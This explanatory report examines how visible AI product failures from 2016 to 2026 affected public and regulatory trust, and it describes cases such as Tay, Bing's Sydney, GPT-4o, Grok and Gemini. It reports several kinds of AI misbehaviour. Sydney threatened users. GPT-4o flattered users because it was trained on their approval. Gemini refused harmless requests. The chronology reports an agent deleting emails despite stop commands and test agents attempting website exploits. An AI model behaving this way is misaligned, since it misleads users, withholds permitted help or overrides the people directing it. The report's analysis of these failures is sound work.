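# Public and Regulatory Trust After Visible AI Product Failures

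## What a visible failure is and what trust means

Artificial intelligence (AI) products have failed publicly since at least 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after it posted racist messages within a day of release. Since then, chatbots have threatened users, an image generator has drawn racially diverse Nazis, families have blamed chatbots for deaths, and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software or websites) have gone beyond their instructions. Companies usually respond with a statement and a fix, and authorities sometimes respond with an investigation or a law. The effect on trust is harder to establish, including who stops trusting whom and what evidence would show it.

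### Failures, faults and misuse

A visible failure is a fault or harm in a released or tested AI system that the news reports widely. If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee to a thousand customers and no journalist hears of it, it is not a visible failure. The customers who notice may stop believing the chatbot, but nobody else has a reason to change their mind. A failure's visibility may not match its severity, because the press favours surprising or controversial incidents, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*.

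Deliberate misuse differs from a product failure because the system does what its user wants. A voice-cloning tool is working when a fraudster uses it to copy a daughter's voice and fake her kidnapping. Misuse can also involve a failure when people expected the maker to block the request. If a chatbot produces a sexual image of a real person on demand, the user has misused it and the maker's safeguards have also failed.

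Official definitions are broader. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Because the definition of an incident includes use, it covers the voice-cloning fraudster, and it does not require that anyone heard about the event. An AI agent's failed attempt to break into a website during a test would be a hazard in the OECD's terms, and also a visible failure if it made headlines.

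### What counts as trust

Public trust is people's expectation that an AI system, or the company behind it, will behave competently and in good faith. The standard definition in management research also requires a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, whether or not you can monitor or control it, because you expect it to do something that matters to you (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes trusting beliefs about the other party's competence and integrity from trusting intentions, which are the readiness to take that risk.

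Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that the vast majority of survey questions about AI ask what people think. They warn that thoughts, feelings and actions do not translate directly into one another.

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing one trusts. Duenser and Douglas (2023) emphasize this distinction in *Who to Trust, How and Why* because users can distrust a sound system or trust a poor one. A fall in trust after a failure is therefore not necessarily a loss. If people had trusted a chatbot's medical advice more than its accuracy justified, news of the failure brought their trust closer to the right level.

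Concern is worry about AI's effects, and surveys measure it separately from trust. A translator may worry about a translation model because they fully expect it to work. Liking a chatbot also differs from trusting it, since a person can enjoy its company without believing its answers about tax law.

Use is an especially poor measure of trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes "reliance without trust", in which someone delegates a task to a system while trusting it little or not at all. Mayer and colleagues had already explained why people might cooperate with a party they distrust, for example because they lack alternatives or because outside controls are in place.

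An office worker might draft letters with a chatbot every day because her employer bought the licence. She knows from experience that it writes good letters, but she checks every figure in them and suspects that the company behind it would sell her conversations if it could. In Duenser and Douglas's terms, she has rational trust in the tool, based on its past performance, and affinitive distrust of its maker, whose values she does not share. She might also have procedural trust, which is confidence in the rules that bind the company, or she may simply have no choice at work. If her chatbot made headlines for a failure, she might keep using it just as much, and a researcher who looked only at usage would miss any change in her trust.

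Many US adults use AI chatbots even though they distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that 49 percent use chatbots and 59 percent distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. These shares add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent of adults must do both, and the true share is probably much higher.

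### Trust in what?

A person can trust or distrust a product or brand, AI as a technology, and the authorities that oversee it. Any of these attitudes can change without the others changing. After a chatbot scandal, one user may lose faith only in that brand and switch to a rival. Another may decide that all chatbots are alike. This is an example of spillover, the spread of distrust to systems or companies that had no part in the failure. Someone else may mainly blame the government for allowing the product to be released.

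These attitudes do affect one another, though. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, observes that trust in a diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the healthcare system around it. "Trust in AI" is also an imprecise term, because people judge AI by what it is for. YouGov found no US industry in which net trust in AI (the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it) was above zero.

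Anger at a company does not necessarily lead people to trust its regulator. Dreksler and colleagues found general public support for regulating AI, but low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves and often little more trust in governments. In the Pew survey, distrust of government regulation was 67 percent, higher than distrust of companies.

To show that a failure cost a company trust, a researcher needs answers to the same question about that company from comparable people before and after the event. Asking the same question about a rival that had no scandal would help separate the effect of the failure from a general decline in trust in AI. Such data are scarce, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

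### Regulatory trust

Authorities rarely answer opinion surveys, so their trust has to be read from their acts. Regulatory trust is how far an authority relies on a company's own assurances instead of demanding proof, imposing duties or restricting the product. Official acts form a rough ladder, with trust falling at each step:

1. The authority accepts the company's assurances.
2. It asks questions, and the company writes the answers.
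3. It opens an investigation and seeks evidence that the company did not select.
4. It orders changes to the product.
5. It suspends the product until the company meets its conditions.
6. Lawmakers pass legislation, which binds companies with a clean record as well.

On this reasoning, control replaces trust. Duenser and Douglas similarly argue that people who ask for more transparency are asking for more control, and that with more control they have less need to trust. An authority that inspects a company's test logs no longer has to take the company's word for what they contain. A product's presence on the market is therefore weak evidence of regulatory trust, because the authority may be relying on inspections and penalties instead.

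The ladder is an imperfect measure of trust because authorities differ in their powers. The city of Zhuzhou in China could suspend a robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians in December 2025. A consumer agency with no power to license chatbots might distrust a company just as deeply but only be able to send letters. Legislation is the hardest step to interpret, because lawmakers may have wanted the law for years, or may be responding more to voters than to their own judgement of the company.

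### Competence and integrity

People also differ in how they explain a failure. They may see it as a competence failure, in which the system or its makers were not good enough, or as an integrity failure, which they attribute to bad faith or indifference. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, divides integrity failures into behaviour that looks indifferent to the user and behaviour that looks malicious.

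Kim and colleagues explain why a charge of bad faith should do more damage than a charge of incompetence. People assume that a skilled performer can have a bad day but an unskilled one cannot produce a brilliant result, so they treat a single success as strong evidence of skill and a single failure as weak evidence of incompetence. They judge honesty in the opposite way. They assume that dishonest people behave well when someone is watching and that honest people do not cheat at all, so one proven deceit outweighs a long record of good behavior.

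That account concerns judgements of people and may not apply to software. Duenser and Douglas hold that a technology cannot betray anyone as a person can. On the view they describe, users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Users may not make this distinction. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which people judged chatbots much as they judge other humans, on integrity as well as competence. Users can therefore blame the chatbot, the company, or both for bad faith.

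The same failure can be read as incompetence or as bad faith. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that xAI presented this as a failure of content controls. Critics replied that the harm was predictable because the company had chosen to weaken the guardrails. A company suspected of bad faith has an obvious reason to plead incompetence, so its own description of a failure is not enough to establish which kind it was.

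### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. That text includes abuse, conspiracy theories and falsehoods, so the model becomes able to produce those too.

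Developers next fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of example answers, and on ratings of its own answers, to make the kind of answers they want more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model becomes more sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter and agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

Finally, the operator gives the chatbot a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before anything the user writes. It might set the chatbot's name, tone and forbidden subjects. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and one careless line can alter every conversation at once. Many products also have separate filters that check inputs and outputs. An agent has all of this plus access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a database, so a bad prediction can lead it to take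 a harmful action.

Nobody writes the individual answers in advance. Duenser and Douglas note that systems that depend on training data may be more likely than other software to behave in ways their developers did not anticipate. Developers still choose the data, the ratings, the prompt and the filters, and after a failure people often argue about which of those choices caused it.

### Chronology, 2016 to 2026

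Richards and colleagues describe several of the early cases below. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists most of the cases from December 2025 to May 2026, and some of these rest only on allegations or press reports.

- March 2016: Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets within 24 hours of its launch.
- May 2016: A Tesla on Autopilot hits a crossing truck and its owner dies, the first recorded death involving a self-driving car.
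- October 2017: A new chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gives racist and pro-violence replies.
- March 2018: An Uber test vehicle kills a pedestrian in Arizona, the first such death involving a self-driving car.
- February 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot declares its love to a *New York Times* journalist.
- May 2023: A helpline chatbot gives dieting advice to people with eating disorders.
- February 2024: Google's Gemini produces racially diverse Nazis, and Google pauses its images of people.
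- October 2024: A Florida mother sues Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's suicide.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot sycophantic.
- July 2025: Grok praises Hitler, and xAI temporarily suspends its text replies.
- August 2025: The parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI over his suicide.
- December 2025: Zhuzhou suspends a robotaxi service after a vehicle strikes two pedestrians.
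- January 2026: Grok makes sexualised images of real women and children at the request of users on X.
- February 2026: An OpenClaw agent reportedly tries to delete the emails of a Meta AI alignment director despite commands to stop.
- March 2026: An internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gives advice that exposes sensitive data to unauthorised employees.
- May 2026: Meta's AI support bot reportedly enables takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts.
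- October 2026: Agents under test by the safety firm Trajectory Labs attempt exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of such cases, and its editors build it mainly from news reports. Stanford HAI puts its total for 2025 at 362 incidents, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. Before 2022, the yearly total had stayed under 100. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected.

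Even the yearly total changes, because editors keep adding old cases. TechRound reported an earlier Cybernews tally of 346 cases for 2025. Deepfakes accounted for 179 of those, just over half. Many deepfake cases are frauds in which the software worked as its user intended, so the total is not a count of product failures.

The database also doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Richards and colleagues warn that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence, and that this database draws almost exclusively on English-language media. According to Atherton, an editor of the database, the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because election deepfakes there prompted Atherton to search older local coverage. If Atherton had searched another country's coverage instead, the geographic distribution of entries would be different.

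The OECD (2025) noted that media coverage of incidents seemed to be growing, but more slowly than AI news as a whole. More people were also using AI, and neither collection adjusts its count for the amount of use, so the total could rise even if products failed less often per conversation.

A count that follows the news has one advantage for studying trust, since people can react only to failures they hear about. But the database is a rough measure of publicity too. Richards and colleagues found that the number of articles filed under an incident often depends on a single prolific contributor. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added no new information or when time ran out.

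## Chatbots with erratic or offensive personas

A chatbot's persona is the tone, character and opinions that run through its replies. When a persona goes wrong, any user can publish a screenshot within minutes, so these failures easily reach the news even when nobody suffers a measurable injury. Since 2016, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have each withdrawn or restricted a chatbot because of such a failure. Authorities apparently took no action over most of these episodes, but several reacted within days to Grok's July 2025 posts.

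### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated a young, good-natured American woman, and its replies were meant to be funny, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Within hours it was repeating users' abuse, and it soon began writing racially and politically charged messages of its own.

Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning. A bot that adapts to everyone who talks to it will adapt to people who want to corrupt it. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that this had happened through "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft did not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of its abusive output Tay copied from users and how much it generated itself.

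Microsoft took Tay offline within about a day. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally brought Tay back during a test five days later, and the bot tweeted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again.

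Commentators disagreed about whether to blame Tay's makers or Twitter's users. Some compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that millions of young Chinese people confided in XiaoIce and that some of the press called it the "nicer" bot. The comparison seems to suggest that Twitter's users were to blame, but the two bots also ran on different networks, in different languages and under different rules.

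According to Richards and colleagues, no regulation applied to Tay, and Microsoft's only response was the blog post. They contrast this with a later incident in which Microsoft harmed an organisation rather than individual users, and opened an official inquiry within a month.

### Bing's "Sydney", February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. In long conversations with some of the users gradually admitted from a waiting list, the bot called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and became argumentative, threatening or amorous. *Bing*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), collects examples, including one in which the bot told a user it would not harm them unless they harmed it first. GeekWire reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the bot declared its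 love for him, and wrote that he had been unable to sleep afterwards.

Microsoft offered two causes in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to reply in the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations fit how the product worked. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that at each turn the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for the system prompt. As a chat grew longer, more of the model's input came from the user and from its own earlier replies. Any strange replies became part of the pattern that the model continued.

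Before opening the preview, Microsoft ran many rounds of red-team testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. The testers missed the problem or underrated it. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats.

Microsoft was upbeat at first, reporting that 71 percent of ratings for Bing's AI-powered answers were positive and calling "social entertainment" a use it had not fully foreseen. The ratings came from early volunteers judging search answers, so they are little evidence of how anyone felt about Sydney. Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. It added that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

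The cap left the model unchanged but stopped conversations before they reached the length at which the persona tended to appear, and cleared the model's memory of the exchange each time. Many users complained and asked for longer chats. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Microsoft raised the limits within days to six turns per session and 60 per day, and added the chatbot to its phone apps less than a week after the fixes. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) put them at 30 turns per session and 300 per day by 1 June.

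Those complaints suggest that at least some early users still wanted long conversations with the bot. But they had joined a waiting list to try it, so they were probably more forgiving than the public. Regulators do not appear to have opened any case against Microsoft over Sydney.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users noticed that it now praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the chatbot had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT answered with lines celebrating hunger.

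OpenAI gave the fullest account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Several reward signals steer fine-tuning. They measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

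An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 percent of the reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effect worse in some cases.

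OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update:

- Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that decided a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to earn better ratings, so flattery would tend to improve its results. The testers' impressions were the only evidence of the problem that didn't depend on those ratings. OpenAI launched the model despite them, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

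By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May revealed that testers had raised doubts and been overruled. In it, the company also promised that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block future launches. Willison (2025), who had also found the first post thin, was delighted with the second and likened it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

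Officials do not seem to have acted against OpenAI over the flattery itself. In July a Georgetown Law policy brief, *Tech Brief*, identified areas that might need more scrutiny, but it was prompted by a *New York Times* article about users whom chatbot conversations had sent "spiraling". Lawsuits over ChatGPT, which began in August, concerned deaths and other serious harm.

### Grok, May 2025

Unlike the other modern chatbots in this section, Grok answers users publicly on X, a social network that xAI also owns. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting "white genocide" into unrelated conversations. The phrase refers to the claim, for which there is little evidence, that white South Africans face racial extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics and got a reply about South Africa. Platformer's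 *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI then posted a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

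xAI did not say who had made the change or how. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its instructions, and it may have picked up the phrase from posts on X. VentureBeat thought that a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment were all possible, and noted that Musk had himself amplified similar claims about South Africa. xAI had also used the explanation before. It had blamed a rogue employee in February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls.

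### Grok, July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". An update that weekend told the chatbot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk's Grok chatbot* (2025). By 8 July Grok was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Grok sent Polish users obscene abuse of their prime minister, Donald Tusk, and Notes from Poland (2025) reprinted some of it.

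xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and deleted posts. Late on 11 July it apologised for "horrific behavior" in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A software change on the night of 7 July had, xAI said, accidentally brought back a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines, the company ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three:

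- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

In a thread that began with a hateful post, the instruction about tone would push Grok to reply in the same manner. Microsoft had described a similar tendency in Bing, but Bing drifted into it over a long chat, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to match the thread's tone from the first reply.

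Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which partly blames users, although Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that on 12 July he complained of "too much garbage" in the underlying model and said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt. The three accounts could all be partly true, since a model trained on hateful text might produce more of it when instructed to match a hostile user's tone. But they imply that different people were responsible. The lines that xAI listed also omit the reported instruction to make politically incorrect claims.

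The safeguards xAI had promised in May did not prevent the July failure. The company said the fault had entered through an "upstream code path", so people who read the published prompts may have been unable to spot it. If xAI's account is right, the retired lines came back by accident, but someone at the company had presumably written them on purpose.

### Official reactions to Grok

Turkey acted first, when a court in Ankara on 9 July blocked some of Grok's content over insults to President Erdoğan, to the republic's founder, Atatürk, and to religious values. Prosecutors also opened an investigation, as Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that the order covered about 50 posts and left the chatbot itself available, and that Turkey often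 blocks news sites and social media. Turkey had not previously blocked content from an AI tool, but the court applied laws against insult that were not specific to AI.

On the same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of what they spread. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his letter as calling for "all necessary measures". Gawkowski also said publicly that Poland had mechanisms for shutting off X, but he did not use them.

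The Commission moved more slowly. On 10 July it confirmed that it was in touch with X (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*), and it summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July. On 19 September it sent X written questions that covered the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. Two months later a Commission spokesperson called Grok's output "appalling" (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*). In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok, just after receiving the company's answers to questions about Holocaust denial (CADE, *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*).

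For six months, the European Commission questioned the company and received written answers. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation of Grok after the chatbot had made sexualised images of women and children. The investigation would examine, among other things, whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding its functions to the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. The Commission had also fined X €120 million in December 2025, but over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

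On 14 July, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Swindle (2025), in *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, reported the deal alongside the EU summons. The award shows that the posts did not stop the purchase, but it is weak evidence of trust in Grok's behaviour. Officials had probably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, and they gave xAI the same ceiling as its rivals.

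### Curiosity, error or choice

| Case | Time until the company withdrew or limited it | Main cause the company gave | Official action over the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | About a day | Coordinated abuse by users | None known |
| Bing's Sydney | About ten days | Long chats and imitation of users' tone | None known |
| GPT-4o | Three days to a first fix, five to full rollback | Changes to reward signals | None known |
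| Grok, May | A few hours | Unauthorised prompt change | None known |
| Grok, July | 16 hours | Retired instructions brought back by mistake | Turkish block and investigation; EU questions |

xAI's July failure drew the strongest official reaction even though the company fixed it in less than a day, while Sydney was available for over a week and drew none.

People treated Sydney largely as a curiosity. Willison thought Bing might be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" yet seen. Roose was frightened, but few people suspected Microsoft of intending its search engine to make romantic advances to a journalist. The users were volunteers testing a preview, and their conversations were private until they published them.

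The GPT-4o update looked more like an engineering error, and OpenAI's second post strongly encouraged that reading by tracing the fault through training, testing and release. But OpenAI had also chosen to train the model on users' approval, and then to let that approval outweigh its own experts' doubts. A critic could call that indifference to users' interests rather than inability. However, OpenAI admitted the decision voluntarily.

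Many commentators suspected that Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was behind its failures. The May replies promoted a claim that Musk had amplified, and the July failure came days after he had advertised the new version. xAI had also blamed a rogue employee twice within four months. 404 Media summed up the suspicion by calling language models "reflections of the people who program them". This doesn't prove that Musk ordered the output in either case, but it explains why xAI's technical account, which was about as specific as OpenAI's, persuaded fewer people that the failure was unintentional. These are the views of journalists and specialists, and the wider public may have thought differently.

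No court or regulator acted against a chatbot for a strange persona alone. Flattering users or declaring love to them broke no obvious law. The Turkish court acted on insults to protected figures, and the European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which covers what platforms spread to the public. Tay had also published hate speech on a social network, but in 2016 that law did not exist and Microsoft did not own the network.

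Grok's May and July episodes are a closer comparison because they involved the same company, platform and EU law. The May replies brought no comparable reaction. In July, Grok praised Hitler and insulted heads of government, which gave officials both a legal basis and a personal reason to respond. It was also xAI's third such embarrassment of the year, so officials may simply have lost patience.

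## Biased images and false answers

Grok's July posts were obviously offensive, but false answers and biased images can be harder to notice. A false answer can be polite and fluent, and a biased system can produce thousands of pictures that each look normal. Google has had widely reported failures of both kinds since 2015, in photo labelling, chatbots, image generation and search, and some of its fixes created new problems.

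### The Google Photos label, 2015

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which labelled pictures automatically so that a user could search for "dog" and find pictures of dogs. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and an executive promised to work on recognising dark-skinned faces better, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015).

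Two former employees later blamed the training data, which contained too few photos of Black people. They also said Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. Google's immediate fix was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

That block was still in place eight years later. Reporters searched 44 images for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had the same problem, although the 2015 scandal had not involved Apple. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated that both companies could now tell primates from people but feared damage to their reputations if the feature failed again.

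Google's spokesman said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, had supported removing the label, at least for a while, because people rarely need to search for gorillas. The block prevented a repeat of the insult with little inconvenience to users. But it kept outsiders from seeing whether the underlying image recognition had improved, so they had no new reason to trust it. Alciné told the reporters he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

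### Bard's telescope error, February 2023

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard suggested discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could describe to a nine-year-old. One was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had done so in 2004, and Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February.

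The error was ordinary, since language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true. It became news because Google had chosen the example to show Bard at its best and had apparently not checked it. Bard was not yet open to the public, so the answer had not misled any customers. Google responded that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing.

### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

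At the start of February 2024, Google gave Gemini, the chatbot previously called Bard, the ability to draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. In its first statement, on X, Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". Richards and colleagues note that Google did not apologise in the statement and defended the wide range of people as generally good. On 22 February, Google paused all of Gemini's images of people.

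Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, apologized a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. The first cause explains the Nazis and Vikings, and the second could explain the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group.

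Richards and colleagues judged that official responses of this kind revealed nothing about what the company was learning. That criticism fits the statement on X better than Raghavan's post, which named specific faults. But Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked or why nobody had caught its effects before launch. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that Google had enabled images of people only after multiple internal reviews but had not tested all the ways the feature might misfire.

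### How one correction produced another error

Google was trying to avoid a real bias in image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. If most of the pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, the model will mostly draw white men. According to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, critics had already faulted tools from OpenAI and other companies for depicting mostly white people in professional roles and Black people in stereotypical ones.

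A correction that makes some images more varied can make others less accurate. Suppose that 90 of every 100 doctors a model draws are white. Its maker tunes it to divide all pictures of people evenly among four ethnic groups, and now only 25 of every 100 doctors are white. If the same rule applies to Vikings, 75 of every 100 will belong to groups that a historian would not expect to see.

The new error was also much easier to see because it showed in a single picture. One screenshot of a Black Nazi soldier was enough to embarrass Google. The earlier bias appeared only when someone counted many pictures, since a picture of a white doctor is not wrong in itself.

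Adding exceptions is hard because requests don't always specify who should be shown. Raghavan said that Gemini should obey a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", and it can do so just by following the words of the request. A request for a medieval English king doesn't mention ethnicity, so the model has to infer from the history that a range of ethnicities would be wrong. A request for a king in a fairy tale leaves the choice open, and people disagree about what the model should draw by default.

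### Different lessons from the same pictures

Few people defended the images, but critics disagreed about what had caused them. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Many critics on the right saw the tuning as a deliberate political choice by Google, which would make this an integrity failure. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some of them accused Google's culture of a "pro-diversity bias", while other commentators saw a good-faith but flawed attempt to show variety. The second group considered it a competence failure, because they thought Google's aim was sound but that it needed to test more carefully and take account of context.

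These readings require different fixes. Making Gemini more historically accurate while still varying the race of the doctors it depicts would satisfy people who objected only to the historical mistakes, but not those who objected to the tuning itself. Removing the tuning would bring back the complaint about white professionals. The dispute continued into July 2025, when a US executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing cited such images as an example.

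### The memo and the staged return

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used stronger language than Raghavan. In a memo to staff quoted in The Star's *Google CEO blasts 'unacceptable' Gemini image generation failure* (2024), he wrote that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, and more testing and red-teaming, and he urged staff to focus on products "deserving of our users' trust". Pichai conceded part of the critics' charge by admitting bias as well as inaccuracy, but he did not concede that the bias was deliberate.

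In April, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company would move its responsible AI teams closer to the people who build the models, and that it was standardising its requirements for launching AI features. These changes match the memo's promises, but Google was rapidly expanding its AI products and might have made some of them anyway.

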